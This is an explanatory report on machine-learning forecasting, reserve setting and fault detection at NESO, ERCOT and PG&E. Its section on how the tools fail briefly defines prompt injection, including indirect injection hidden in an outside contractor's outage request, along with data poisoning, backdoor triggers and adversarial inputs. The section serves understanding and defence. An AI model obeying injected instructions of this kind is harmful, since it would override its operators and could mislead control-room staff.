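# AI in electric grid operations: forecasting, fault detection and the ways the tools fail

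## How a power grid is run and what the AI tools do

A power grid is the network of power stations, high-voltage transmission lines, substations and local distribution lines that carries electricity from generators to customers. A grid operator, such as the California ISO, ERCOT in Texas or NESO in Great Britain, keeps supply and demand balanced on a transmission network. A utility owns and runs power lines and serves customers. Kroposki's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* dates the use of AI in energy systems to the if-then "expert systems" of the 1980s. Today machine-learning models, which learn patterns from past data, forecast demand and renewable output and detect faults on the lines. More recently, some organisations have added large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to look up procedures and review planned outages.

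### Keeping supply equal to demand

The wires of a grid store almost no energy, so generators and batteries have to deliver power at the moment customers use it. If they deliver too little, the shortfall is drawn from the energy of the generators' spinning parts, which slow down. The frequency of the alternating current then falls below its normal value of 60 hertz in North America or 50 in Britain. Automatic controls correct a small dip. In a large one, generators start to disconnect to protect themselves, which reduces supply further, and the remaining remedy is to cut off some customers on purpose, which engineers call load shedding.

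Reserve is the generating or storage capacity that a grid operator holds ready for sudden failures, such as the loss of the largest power station on the system, and for errors in the forecast. Holding it costs money, because the plant stands idle or runs below its full output. A more accurate forecast therefore lets the operator hold less, while one that is badly wrong can leave it with too little. Demand can rise far above its usual level. Kroposki gives a typical winter peak in Texas of 57 gigawatts and an extreme one of 67, compared with an actual peak of 69 in February 2021, during a storm that also knocked out power stations.

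*eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) divides the daily work into forecasting load, scheduling generation to meet it, and determining which lines will carry the power. All of this happens in the control room of a grid operator or utility. The people who work there are also called operators, so this report calls them "control-room operators". *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024) reports that those in the United States mostly come from line and substation crews, or from running reactors and shipboard power on military vessels. They tend to distrust new technology and want extreme consistency from their tools, whereas engineers tend to welcome novelty.

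On an ordinary day, control-room operators follow a schedule drawn up the day before and adjust it as the weather and demand change. Anderson and colleagues describe a cycle that operators go through when something looks wrong. The operator notices cues on the displays and in the alarm log, recognises a pattern from earlier events, tests that reading of the situation mentally or with simulation software, and settles on a sequence of actions. Operators working this way usually consider one plausible option at a time and move to another only if the first fails the test. They prefer actions that cost nothing, such as switching a capacitor to raise the voltage or taking a line in or out of service. Their next choice is redispatch, which means ordering generators to produce more or less than in the cheapest plan, and their last is load shedding.

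In an emergency, control-room operators must complete the same cycle in minutes. They usually have 15 minutes to end a violation of a limit that protects a whole interconnected region from collapse. Kroposki puts a flood of alarms at 1,000 an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. Choi and colleagues count 1,926 pages in the standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which is responsible for grid reliability in North America, not counting regional or company manuals. They also report that alerts of the most serious grade, which signal an actual shortage of energy, rose from 6 in 2017 to 25 in 2023. Much of the case for language-model tools is that operators face too many alarms and too much text.

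### One measurement, from sensor to screen

Anderson and colleagues illustrate the process with a synthetic network in a training simulator. Three parallel lines join Seattle and Renton, and one is out of service. A sensor on one of the two remaining lines measures the flow, and substation equipment converts the reading to a digital value. SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) collects this value and thousands of others every few seconds and sends them to the control room. It also carries commands back to open or close switches. SCADA is part of operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment, as opposed to office IT.

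A single reading may be wrong, because sensors lose calibration and communication links fail. State estimation combines many redundant readings with the known layout of the network to find the consistent set of voltages and flows that fits them best. The software can then identify and discard a reading that conflicts with related ones.

The estimate then feeds contingency analysis, which removes one line, transformer or generator at a time from a model of the grid and recalculates the flows. One run may cover more than 9,000 cases for the western interconnection of North America. NERC requires an assessment every 30 minutes, though most utilities run one every five minutes.

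In the Seattle example, the screen shows both remaining lines near 70 percent of their thermal limit. An experienced control-room operator can estimate without software that if one line fails, the other must carry about 140 percent of its limit, an overload of 40 percent. Contingency analysis gives an overload of 34.8 percent, close to that estimate, and the operator acts before anything has failed.

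If nobody acts and the line does fail, protective relays disconnect it. A relay monitors the current and voltage at one piece of equipment and opens a circuit breaker when the readings meet a preset condition. For a short circuit, this happens automatically in a fraction of a second. Most relays follow fixed rules rather than learned models, so they limit the damage that a mistaken AI tool in the control room can do to equipment. They protect customers less well, because when a relay disconnects an overloaded line, the power shifts to other lines, which may also overload and disconnect, and this can cause a regional blackout.

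### The tools, and how much they decide

Forecasting models use weather predictions, past demand and the calendar to predict quantities such as demand at six this evening or solar output in the next half hour. Fault detectors and event classifiers use measurements from the grid. Detectors flag patterns that suggest failing equipment, and classifiers label disturbances, for example as line faults or generator trips. Language-model assistants work mainly with text, answering questions about procedures, drafting reports or proposing actions for staff.

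How much harm a wrong output does depends on what must happen before it affects the equipment. Offline study is the furthest removed, because engineers use the tool for planning and have time to check the result. In shadow mode, the tool runs on live data alongside the existing method, but nobody acts on its output. An advisory tool's output can change what happens on the grid, but only after a person accepts it. Under automatic control, the output takes effect without a person accepting it first.

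Language-model assistants are used cautiously, in roles between offline study and advice. In the eGridGPT design by Choi and colleagues at a US national laboratory, the model drafts options, a simulated copy of the grid tests them, and a control-room operator makes the final choice. Choi and colleagues leave that choice to the operator because the software is not legally accountable and cannot carry out its own suggestions. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) also describes machine learning in real-time operations as decision support that provides recommendations. Fault detectors are usually advisory too, since a crew or a control-room operator investigates the alert, but a utility could connect one to a breaker so that it acts automatically.

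Forecasting models are harder to classify as advisory or automatic. They don't operate switches, but their forecasts can go straight into scheduling software without anyone approving each one, which in practice makes them closer to automatic control than the word "forecast" suggests. Calling assistants advisory can also be misleading. When an operator facing 1,000 alarms an hour reads only a summary, the tool's output determines what the operator looks at.

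Grid operators use AI more for asset management and planning than for live operation. *AI for the Grid*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cites an International Energy Agency survey in which 70 percent of grid operators reported using AI for asset management and planning, but only 23 percent used it in daily operations such as load forecasting. Researchers have proposed AI methods for contingency analysis since the 1970s, but Anderson and colleagues found in 2024 that few if any had reached a utility control room. They blame the grid's constantly changing layout, which makes it hard to assemble valid training data.

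### How the tools fail

Failures can be accidental or deliberate. The standard vocabulary for deliberate failures comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It classifies attacks by the stage at which they occur and by what the attacker wants, controls and knows. It does not cover plain inaccuracy, so hallucination and ordinary drift need definitions from elsewhere.

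A hallucination is a plausible but false output from a language model, such as a nonexistent procedure or breaker. Choi and colleagues associate hallucinations with complex situations in which the model has no simulation to check its answer against. Their remedy, a simulated grid, can expose a switching plan that would overload a line, but it might not catch a misquoted rule.

An adversarial input is data that an attacker has altered, often slightly, so that a trained model gives a wrong output. Vassilev and colleagues call this data an "adversarial example" and the attack "evasion". The attack does not change the model. For instance, an attacker might shift a few temperature values to lower a demand forecast.

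Prompt injection makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's. It works because the application combines trusted instructions and untrusted text into a single input. An attacker can type the text into the tool (direct injection) or place it in something the tool will retrieve, such as an outage request from an outside contractor (indirect injection). Indirect injection seems the greater worry for a control room, where the users are staff but the documents come from many places.

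Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker adds or changes training data so that the finished model makes errors in general or only on cases the attacker has chosen. With a backdoor, the model behaves normally until a particular pattern, called the trigger, appears in its input. An ordinary accuracy test is unlikely to reveal the backdoor because the test data will not contain the trigger.

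Models can also lose accuracy without an attack, through drift, when conditions change after the training data is collected. For example, households install solar panels, a data centre opens, or a new line changes the power flows. Vassilev and colleagues call data "out-of-distribution" if it was collected at a different time, or under different conditions, from the training data.

A utility can estimate the rate of accidental failures by running the tool on enough ordinary cases. Attacks have no such rate, because their success depends on what the attacker can reach and how much the attacker knows. Experimenters therefore state their assumptions about the attacker. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and may only be able to send it queries. White-box results are close to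 a worst case. Vassilev and colleagues note that the widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that cryptography has, and that most defences are used because they appear to work.

### How to read the error figures

A fault detector can raise a false alarm, which is an alert when there is no fault, or miss a real fault. Precision is the share of alerts that turn out to be real, and recall is the share of real faults that the detector catches. Lowering the alert threshold usually raises recall but lowers precision, and crews sent out to too many false alarms may stop taking alerts seriously.

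Precision also depends on how rare faults are, so it can be much higher in laboratory tests than on a live network. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of faults and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of quiet intervals. On a test set with 1,000 faults and 1,000 quiet intervals, it gives 900 correct alerts and 10 false ones, a precision of about 99 percent. On a live network with 100 faults and 100,000 quiet intervals, the same detector gives 90 correct alerts and 1,000 false ones. Its recall is still 90 percent, but its precision is about 8 percent.

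The usual measure of forecast accuracy is mean absolute error, the average size of the gap between forecast and outcome, regardless of whether the forecast was too high or too low. Errors of 200 megawatts too high, 100 too low and 300 too high give a mean absolute error of 200 megawatts. Publications often convert this to a percentage, and the result depends on what they divide by. An error of 200 megawatts is 2 percent of a solar fleet's 10,000 megawatts of installed capacity, but 10 percent of the 2,000 megawatts it produces on a cloudy afternoon. Averaging also hides rare, large errors. A forecast that is off by 100 megawatts in 99 hours and by 5,000 in one hour has a mean absolute error of 149 megawatts. That is slightly better than a forecast that is off by 150 every hour, but only the first could exhaust the reserve.

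## Forecasting solar output and demand in the British and Texan control rooms

Most of Britain's roughly one million solar installations feed local distribution lines rather than the transmission network. Their output therefore appears in NESO's control room mainly as a fall in demand, and an error in the solar forecast also causes an error in the demand forecast. On 12 July 2026, according to NESO's *Incentives July 2026 Report* (2026), solar generation peaked at 15.8 gigawatts and demand on the transmission network fell to 12.9 gigawatts, its lowest of the month.

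### How the British solar forecast works

In 2021 NESO, then called National Grid ESO, began a project with Open Climate Fix, a British non-profit, to build a solar "nowcast", a forecast for the next few hours. Conventional solar forecasts start from numerical weather prediction, a computer simulation of the atmosphere. According to Open Climate Fix's *National Energy System Operator adopts AI solar forecasting to save £30m* (2025), these simulations update only every few hours and often miss rapid changes in cloud. The new tool, Quartz Solar, also uses satellite pictures of the clouds.

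NESO's *Solar PV Nowcasting* (2026), the project's closing report, lists four data sources: weather forecasts from the UK Met Office, images from the European satellite agency EUMETSAT, live output from individual solar systems, and PVLive's estimates of solar output at each grid supply point. A grid supply point is a substation where the transmission network feeds a local one, and Britain has about 300. Open Climate Fix's *Solar PV Nowcasting Using Deep Learning* (2022) adds that Sheffield Solar, which provides PVLive, also supplied five-minute readings from about 750 systems, so that losing one provider would not leave the models without live data.

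The main model, PVNet, grew out of a convolutional neural network, which passes small filters over an image to pick out local patterns such as the edge of a cloud bank. The developers train it on past images and weather predictions paired with the solar output that followed, and an algorithm adjusts the network until its forecasts come close to that output. PVNet forecasts each grid supply point separately and adds up the results. A companion model predicts the national total directly using gradient boosting, which adds together many small decision trees, each fitted to the error left by the earlier ones. Open Climate Fix built it because PVLive's national estimate does not equal the sum of its regional ones. This mismatch also means that the "actual" output used to score solar forecasts is partly an estimate.

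The service uses PVNet for the first six hours of the forecast, a blend of the two models for hours six to eight, and the national model from then until hour 36. This split makes sense because recent cloud images help a lot in forecasting the next hour but very little in forecasting tomorrow, when today's clouds will have dissolved or moved out to sea.

### What the accuracy figures measure

The best-known claim for Quartz Solar is that it is 2.8 times more accurate than NESO's previous forecast. Krasucka (2022) made the claim for Open Climate Fix in March 2022, in *Six Months into the Nowcasting Project Our Results Are Highly Promising*, and Open Climate Fix repeated it in November 2025. It comes from a test on past data, in which the developers trained their models on data from 2020 and scored them on 2021, for forecasts up to two hours ahead. NESO gives a mean absolute error of 650 megawatts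 for its own model and 233 for the best new one, a ratio of 2.8. Further work reduced the error to 190 megawatts on the same test year.

The gap is narrower against later versions of the alternatives. By the end of the project's third stage, NESO found errors 38 percent lower than those of its in-house forecasting platform and 39 percent lower than those of the forecast on the public market-data site. By the same arithmetic as before, a 38 percent lower error makes the forecast 1.6 times more accurate, compared with the earlier figure of 2.8. NESO does not date this comparison. A later upgrade used more weather variables and a second weather model from the European forecasting centre. It improved the forecasts for four to eight hours ahead by about 30 percent and raised the advantage over the in-house platform to just above 40 percent across the first eight hours, which seems the fairer measure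 of what the control room gained.

Large errors fell by more than the average error. The in-house forecast was wrong by a gigawatt on 23 percent of days, and Quartz Solar on 5 percent. Open Climate Fix claimed only to have "halved large errors" in its announcement, but pv magazine's *AI powered solar forecasting helps UK grid operator reduce balancing costs* (2025) reported that forecasting errors in general had halved.

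The forecast entered the control room gradually. The developers showed NESO staff a prototype display in June 2022, and NESO's *Innovation in Action* dates the first operational version to that December. The forecast then ran on a large screen in the control room for more than two years, and engineers consulted it daily. In November 2025, Open Climate Fix announced that the forecast was part of routine operation, from day-ahead scheduling to real-time control. NESO mentions that small pieces of the code broke on a leap day. It reports availability of over 99.5 percent, which allows up to 44 hours a year without a forecast, so the older forecast has to stay usable as a fallback.

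### From forecast error to reserve

A better forecast can reduce the reserve an operator needs, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose forecast errors have a standard deviation (a measure of their typical spread) of 500 megawatts, and the operator holds three times that, 1,500 megawatts, in reserve. If a new model cuts the errors by 20 percent, the standard deviation falls to 400 megawatts and the reserve to 1,200, freeing 300 megawatts. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the risk stays the same, with a shortage larger than the reserve in about one half-hour in 740 both before and after the change.

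Extreme errors are more common in real forecasts than in a bell curve. Suppose the standard deviation is still 500 megawatts, but in 1 percent of half-hours the forecast is wrong by 3,000 megawatts because the model handles some conditions badly, such as fog that fails to clear. Half of these large errors are shortages. The ordinary errors then have a standard deviation of about 402 megawatts. A new model that reduces this to 266 but leaves the large errors unchanged will cut the overall figure from 500 to 400. By the three-times rule, the operator can again release 300 megawatts of reserve. But the large shortages are as frequent as before, and each now exceeds the reserve by 1,800 megawatts instead of 1,500. To have enough reserve for all but one half-hour in 365, the operator needs 3,000 megawatts with either model, so the new model doesn't allow it to release any.

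Errors of this size happen in Britain. NESO reports that in July 2026 the day-ahead demand forecast was wrong by 813 megawatts on average and by 4.1 gigawatts at worst. Watt-Logic, a blog critical of NESO, puts the largest error relative to demand at 27 percent, on 13 June 2026.

NESO's Dynamic Reserve Setting project avoids the three-times rule by predicting the extreme directly. In 2021, when the project began, NESO calculated its reserve levels only twice a year, at the clock changes, according to its *Probabilistic Machine Learning Solution for Dynamic Reserve Setting*. In *Dynamic Reserve Setting*, Evans, Kalair and colleagues (2022) describe a proof-of-concept replacement built by the Smith Institute, a mathematics consultancy. For every half-hour from January 2018 to September 2021, they added up everything that had gone wrong since the forecast: demand higher than expected, less wind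 or imported power, and power stations with less spare capacity than planned. They then trained models to recommend a reserve that this total would exceed in only one half-hour in 365, roughly the 99.7th percentile.

The training method is quantile regression, which uses a lopsided penalty. If *y* is the total error that occurred and *q* is the recommended reserve, the penalty is 0.997 × (*y* − *q*) when the reserve was too small and 0.003 × (*q* − *y*) when it was too large. A missing megawatt therefore adds 332 times as much to the penalty as a surplus one, and the average penalty is lowest when the error exceeds *q* in 0.3 percent of cases. The inputs include the average wind speed forecast and its variation across the country, expected wind and solar output, the previous day's demand and whether the day is a bank holiday. There are 24 models, one for each lead time from one to 24 hours,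 and their recommendations are due by 11 am for the day that starts at 5 the next morning.

Control-room engineers had said they could not work with a "black box", so each recommendation comes with a breakdown of how much each input raised or lowered it. For 6.30 pm on 2 June 2021, the model started from a baseline of 3,553 megawatts, added 473 for the expected output of small wind farms, subtracted 114 for the time of day, and after several smaller adjustments arrived at 3,995. NESO reports that the engineers liked these breakdowns.

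On past data, the new model looked much safer than NESO's existing method. Evans and colleagues found too little reserve in 0.43 percent of half-hours with the new model, against 2.66 percent with the existing method, and a worst shortfall of 1,490 megawatts, against 4,406. They warn that the comparison is not direct, because the two methods define the required reserve differently. The test also favoured the new model because they picked the test days at random from the whole period, so the model had trained on days just before and after each of them, an advantage that no live forecast has. The new model's 0.43 percent is still above the target of about 0.3 percent.

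It is less clear whether the model also saves reserve. NESO gave Evans and colleagues results only for half-hours when the old method held too little reserve, so they could not compare how often each method held too much. NESO's completion report describes the total volume as similar to before but better timed. Yet NESO elsewhere credits the proof of concept with a potential saving of around 300 megawatts per half-hour, and Smith Institute's *National Energy System Operator* projects more than 300 "once implemented into the live environment". A model that recommends about the same total cannot also free 300 megawatts in the average half-hour. In the completion report, NESO planned to run the model in shadow mode next, and live results of that kind would settle the question.

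The £30 million a year figure for Quartz Solar also comes from the reserve model. The project team fed the solar forecasts into the model, again on past data, and found that it recommended up to 96 megawatts less reserve per half-hour. NESO values this at "up to" £30 million a year, but Open Climate Fix announced it as "at least" £30 million. NESO also gives a separate estimate of over £40 million, based on a rule of thumb that each 10 megawatt cut in demand forecast error saves about £20 million a year. Neither estimate is a measured change in balancing costs, which was one of the project's original success criteria. Such a change would be hard to measure, because £30 million a year is £2.5 million a month, and the cost of balancing the British system rose from £239 million in May 2026 to £319 million in June.

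### Averaging several forecasts in Texas

ERCOT has built machine-learning tools to forecast two quantities that hardly mattered to a grid operator ten years ago. One is the state of charge of the batteries on its network, which determines whether they will have energy to sell in the evening. The other is large flexible load, the demand from very large customers, such as cryptocurrency mines and some data centres, that can cut their consumption when power is expensive. The tools do not forecast total Texan demand. ERCOT updates them hourly, and they forecast in five-minute steps for the next two hours and in hourly steps for the next day and week.

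NESO's solar service switches models by horizon, whereas ERCOT runs seven models and averages their forecasts. Averaging helps when the models make different mistakes, which partly cancel. If each of *n* models has errors with standard deviation *σ*, and any two models' errors have correlation *ρ*, the error of the average forecast has a standard deviation of *σ*√(1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)*ρ*). For seven models with a standard deviation of 100 megawatts each, that is 38 megawatts if their errors are uncorrelated and 91 if the correlation is 0.8. ERCOT's models are probably closer to the second case, because all seven learn from the same history and six of them (a single decision tree, random forest, AdaBoost, bagging, gradient boosting and extreme gradient boosting) normally consist of decision trees. The seventh, support vector regression, fits a smooth function.

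An average can also hide a useful disagreement. If six models predict 500 megawatts and one predicts 1,200, the average is 600, and a reader who sees only that figure can't tell that one model disagreed. ERCOT deals with part of this problem by keeping one model out of the average. This model, a long short-term memory network, is a neural network that carries information forward as it works through a sequence, and it provides an additional forecast for some extreme weather conditions. ERCOT does not explain how staff should choose between this forecast and the average when they disagree. It also gives no average error or baseline for its tools, so its description shows how a grid operator combines forecasts but not how much combining them improves accuracy.

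Unlike NESO, ERCOT has not yet extended its forecasting tools to setting reserve. It calculates its need for reserve and similar services once a year, and acknowledges that this can sometimes underestimate the need. Its list of possible future uses of machine learning includes a tool that would recognise weather patterns in which forecasts tend to go wrong and warn operators of the risk.

### Drift, and how operators correct it

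Drift in a forecasting model takes two forms. The inputs can move outside the range of the training data, as in a record heatwave, or their relation to demand can change while the inputs still look normal, which is harder to notice.

The lockdowns of spring 2020 are the standard example of a change in how demand relates to the weather and the calendar. Offices, schools and factories had closed, and people who would have been on a train at eight in the morning were still at home. Models trained on ordinary working days therefore forecast too much demand and put the morning peak too early. Models that adapted to the closures were wrong again when the offices reopened. The lockdowns did not affect solar panels, so Open Climate Fix could train on data from 2020 without trouble.

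Data centres are harder to handle than lockdowns because demand does not return to its old pattern. A new one can add as much demand as a town within months, and temperature and the day of the week do little to predict its consumption. A decision tree predicts from averages of the cases it trained on, so its forecast stays flat once the inputs go beyond the range in its training data. If large customers have doubled their connected capacity since the last training run, six of ERCOT's seven models will tend to forecast too low together, and averaging their forecasts will not remove the shared error.

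Some of these customers also react to the forecast. In Texas, large customers' transmission charges depend on how much they use during the peak interval of each of the four summer months, so they try to predict the peak and switch off. A forecast of a peak may therefore help prevent it, and the model will then score badly even though its warning was useful. ERCOT lists detecting this behaviour, and responses to price in general, among the uses it would like to develop.

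The table gives an idea of how errors accumulate in live operation. It shows the mean absolute error, in megawatts, of NESO's day-ahead demand forecast. NESO measures the error itself for every half-hour. The 2024 figures come from its *End-Scheme Incentives Report* (2025) and the others from its July 2026 report.

| Month | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April | 687 | 671 | 754 |
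| May | 610 | 692 | 735 |
| June | 565 | 616 | 922 |
| July | 528 | 584 | 813 |

Some of this increase has causes other than drift. As the number of solar panels grows, the same percentage error means more megawatts. In its *Incentives June 2026 (Q1) Report* (2026), NESO attributes part of the error in early summer to record temperatures. In July, its older forecasting tools had repeated faults while it moved its IT systems. But NESO names solar as the largest influence. Its new solar models, which it does not identify as Open Climate Fix's, perform well under clear or fully overcast skies and badly when conditions change. These figures are compatible with the results for Quartz Solar, because its advantage is greatest a few hours ahead and these forecasts are published the previous morning.

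Wind forecasts, by contrast, improved. NESO released a new wind model in November 2024, and in July 2026 its error was 3.2 percent of capacity, against a five-year average of 4.3 percent. Calm weather that month helped, but NESO had still replaced the wind model, whereas the machine-learning replacement for its demand models was late and expected in the third quarter of 2026.

The simplest way to detect drift is to keep the sign of the error, which mean absolute error discards. Random errors fall on both sides of zero and roughly cancel over a week or two, whereas a model that has drifted is too high, or too low, day after day. For reserve models, the check is how often the error exceeds the recommended reserve. A model with a target of 0.3 percent should recommend too little reserve in about four half-hours a month, or about nine if the true rate has doubled. Because these counts are small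 and the shortfalls tend to cluster on the same days, it could take many months to distinguish drift from bad luck.

Before retraining, staff also need to rule out a fault in the data. ERCOT traced most pricing anomalies in its real-time market to wrong inputs to the software that schedules generators, and some had gone unnoticed for more than six months. Someone who falsified a forecast's inputs could produce the same symptoms, and retraining on those inputs would build the error into the model.

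If the data is sound, the usual remedy is to retrain the model on recent months or give it inputs that update automatically, such as the previous day's demand, which Dynamic Reserve Setting uses. ERCOT expects to need to tune its models continuously, and admits that few of its staff are trained to do so. Staff can also intervene before a new model is ready. At NESO, for example, they can use the Smith Institute dashboard to change a recommended reserve and see how that alters the risk.

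### General-purpose forecasting models

Some developers hope to avoid much of this local retraining with time-series foundation models. They train one large model on many unrelated series, such as sales, traffic and temperatures. A grid operator then gives it the recent history of demand and receives a forecast, without training anything. This could help where a new data centre has only a few weeks of history. The California ISO has run an early trial of such models against classical baselines, though how much the trial shows depends on the quality of those baselines. Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned utility, entered a forecasting agreement with Google in 2026, but the agreement itself is not evidence of accuracy.

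In settled weather, it is hard to beat a forecast that demand will be the same as at this hour last week. A fair comparison would give the classical model and the foundation model the same weather forecast, and test them only on months after the foundation model's release. Grid operators publish their past demand, so the training data of a model built on large public datasets may already include the figures for any earlier test period.

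## Detecting faults early on Californian distribution lines

Fault detectors are harder to score than NESO's demand forecasts, which can be checked against actual demand every half-hour. A utility often can't tell whether an alert was right until someone inspects the equipment, and it may learn of a missed defect only when the part fails. In California, a failing part can start a wildfire. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the state's largest investor-owned utility, has nearly a third of its lines in districts that the state classes as a high fire threat. According to Filsinger Energy Partners' *PG&E Independent Safety Monitor Status Update Report* (2026), PG&E's equipment started 1,382 fires in 2021, the peak year, and 879 in 2025, when none exceeded 100 acres. Filsinger has monitored PG&E's safety since 2022, under an arrangement that the state's utilities commission approved after PG&E's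 bankruptcy. It inspects some equipment itself, but its figures on sensors are mostly PG&E's own counts.

PG&E uses two sensor systems to look for parts that are failing but still work. Distribution fault anticipation (DFA), from Texas A&M University, analyses the current and voltage of a whole circuit at the substation. Early fault detection (EFD), from IND Technology, uses radio sensors along the line. Both systems only send reports to staff, while relays and fuses still clear short circuits by fixed rules.

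### From a waveform to a report

Each DFA monitor is a rack-mounted box in a substation, connected to the instrument transformers that already supply relays with scaled-down copies of the circuit's current and voltage. *New Tools in the Fight to Reduce Wildfire Ignition*, a T&D World article by two PG&E engineers, describes how the monitor works. It digitises the current and voltage signals continuously and saves a recording when it detects even a small anomaly. Its software compares the recording with the "fingerprints" of known conditions, such as an arcing clamp or a faulty capacitor, and sends a summary to a central server. Staff can read the summary in a web browser within minutes.

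The signatures of failing equipment come from years of recordings on working circuits. *Distribution Fault Anticipator (DFA)*, from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, credits Texas A&M researchers with identifying them. Russell (2019), in *Distribution Fault Anticipation Technology*, lists the methods the software uses to match them. A fuzzy expert system classifies events using if-then rules whose conditions can be partly true, so a burst of current can count as "short" to a degree of 0.7. Dynamic time warping stretches or compresses one waveform to test how well it fits another. A finite state machine tracks the order of events, such as a fault, a breaker opening and the breaker closing again. Clustering groups recurrent faults that look alike, and it is the only method on the list that normally finds its categories in the data. DFA is therefore closer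 to the expert systems of the 1980s than to a neural network.

Russell's main example is a single clamp that arced 2,333 times in 21 days. DFA condensed these events into one line of a report. DFA was running in shadow mode, and the utility had no other notice of the problem for 19 days. Crews then made four trips, struggled to find the cause, and replaced two transformers that were not faulty.

Even with a DFA report, staff would still have had to find the clamp. The current in a short circuit depends mainly on the impedance (opposition to alternating current) of the wire leading to it, so engineers can use the current to calculate the distance to the fault. The current through an arcing clamp depends mainly on other factors, such as how much power the customers beyond it are using. DFA can identify the circuit and the type of problem, but staff need other clues to locate it.

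The PG&E engineers show how this works with a case from their trial. Two wires short-circuited, and fuses cleared the 3,104-ampere fault in a fortieth of a second. A device on the circuit then began to arc. A large current can damage contacts, so the device was probably on the path of the fault current. The arcing resumed as soon as a crew replaced the fuses, which meant the device was beyond them. DFA estimated that the device was carrying 84 kilovolt-amperes, a small part of a circuit's load. A small cluster of smart meters had also logged voltage disturbances when DFA recorded arcing. The device took 11 days to fail completely. In another PG&E case, the same process took less than an hour, too little time for a search of this kind.

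By May 2025, PG&E was routinely using DFA to detect two problems, according to Filsinger Energy Partners' *ISM Status Update Report 6* (2025). The first is conductor slap, in which fault current makes wires swing into each other elsewhere on the circuit. The second is brief arcing in the elbow-shaped connectors of underground cables. A tool that combines DFA with smart-meter data was still in development.

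### Locating a defect by radio

A cracked insulator or a broken wire strand can produce partial discharge, tiny sparks that bridge only part of the gap between conductors. Each spark emits a radio-frequency pulse that travels along the line in both directions. Early fault detection (EFD) sensors record when the pulse arrives, and pairs of sensors with GPS-grade clocks can locate the source from the difference in arrival times.

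Suppose two sensors stand 4,000 metres apart and a pulse reaches sensor A four microseconds before sensor B. The pulse travels at close to the speed of light, about 300 metres per microsecond, so B is 1,200 metres farther from the source than A. The two distances add up to 4,000 metres, which puts the source 1,400 metres from A and 2,600 from B. A timing error of one microsecond would shift the result by 150 metres, or a few pole spans.

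The system then adds up the discharge at each location over time, which makes a persistent defect stand out from stray noise. According to Filsinger Energy Partners' *ISM Status Update Report 5* (2024), however, EFD and DFA can indicate where a part may fail but not when, and minor damage can produce many detections for several years. A high count is therefore weak evidence that a repair is urgent.

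Machine learning would help most here, by sorting detections by type and severity. EPRI's *IND.T EFD Device* mentions "advanced analytics", but in May 2025 PG&E was still working with the vendor on machine-learning classification. PG&E wanted that classification before using EFD to support routine inspections.

A third PG&E system, SmartDetect, relies more on machine learning and needs no new hardware on the line. According to Filsinger Energy Partners' *ISM Status Update Report 7* (2025), it combines two models of the transformers that supply homes. The first predicts which transformers are likely to fail and was trained on meter voltages, loading, weather and past failures. The second uses circuit physics to estimate the voltage drop across each transformer. Engineers review the results before anyone visits the site. PG&E has retrained the first model on its successful interventions as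 well as on transformers that failed. This adds training examples, but PG&E can't observe whether a transformer it replaced early would have failed.

### Fallen wires that draw little current

In a high-impedance fault, current escapes from the line through something that conducts poorly, such as dry soil, asphalt or a tree. An ordinary overcurrent relay usually misses it because the relay opens the breaker only when the current exceeds a setting, which has to be higher than the current customers draw on the hottest evening of the year.

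On a 12,000-volt circuit, each wire is at about 6,900 volts relative to the ground. A fault with a total impedance of 2 ohms draws about 3,500 amperes, and the relay trips at once. If the wire lands on dry ground and the impedance is 700 ohms, the fault draws only about 10 amperes. On a circuit already carrying 300 amperes, that isn't enough to trip a relay set at 600, and the same increase could come from a few dozen air conditioners. But those 10 amperes release nearly 70 kilowatts of heat, mostly where the wire touches the ground, which is enough to light dry grass.

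The easiest remedy is to measure the current returning through the ground rather than the current in the wires. PG&E's three-wire circuits have very little ground current until a fault occurs, so a relay can use a low threshold. Four-wire circuits have a neutral wire that carries the imbalance between the other three, and ground current rises and falls with demand, so a relay with a low threshold would trip on ordinary evenings.

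PG&E has also added downed conductor detection, software in line equipment that looks for the electrical pattern of a wire arcing against the ground. Unlike DFA and EFD, it cuts the power automatically. By late 2025 it covered 85 percent of the company's lines in high-fire-risk areas.

Fault-detection systems still miss faults. PG&E studied 171 fires that its equipment started in high-fire-risk areas in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 71 began on circuits where it had switched on its "fast-trip" settings, which make protective devices more sensitive and quicker to cut power. High-impedance faults were involved in 39 of the 71, and in about 21 of those (55 percent), no protective device tripped. PG&E has since lowered its ground-current thresholds and installed more detectors.

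Engineers have also tried using neural networks to detect high-impedance faults. *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning in Power System Protection*, a 2023 report by Hu, Mulawarman and colleagues for the relaying committee of the IEEE, the electrical engineers' professional body, classes this as an "emerging" application rather than an existing one. The network outputs a relative probability of a fault, so an engineer still has to choose the threshold at which to act.

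Existing applications include a neural network for a narrower task, detecting when an arc on a disconnected transmission wire has gone out. After a breaker disconnects one wire of a line because of a fault, current induced by the other wires can sustain the arc, and closing the breaker too early brings the fault back. This is probably easier to learn than detecting a fallen wire, because the breaker's opening fixes the moment at which to look. A wire can fall at any time and land on sand, wet grass or concrete, and recordings of real cases are scarce. Another classifier in the report was trained on 3,495 simulated disturbances, but the committee had only 81 actual events to test it on.

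### What PG&E's sensors have found

The table gives PG&E's 2025 results, as Filsinger Energy Partners report them. For comparison, it includes Gridscope, a pole-mounted box with a vibration sensor and a microphone.

| System | Units at end of 2025 | Share of high-fire-risk lines covered | Cases with a benefit | Fires avoided, by PG&E's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DFA | 112 | 32.5% | 50, together with EFD | 1 |
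| EFD | 536 | 3.6% | Counted with DFA | 1 |
| Gridscope | 20,068 | 5.0% | 237 | 2 |
| SmartDetect | Uses existing meters | 96% of meters in high-threat districts | 662 | 13 |

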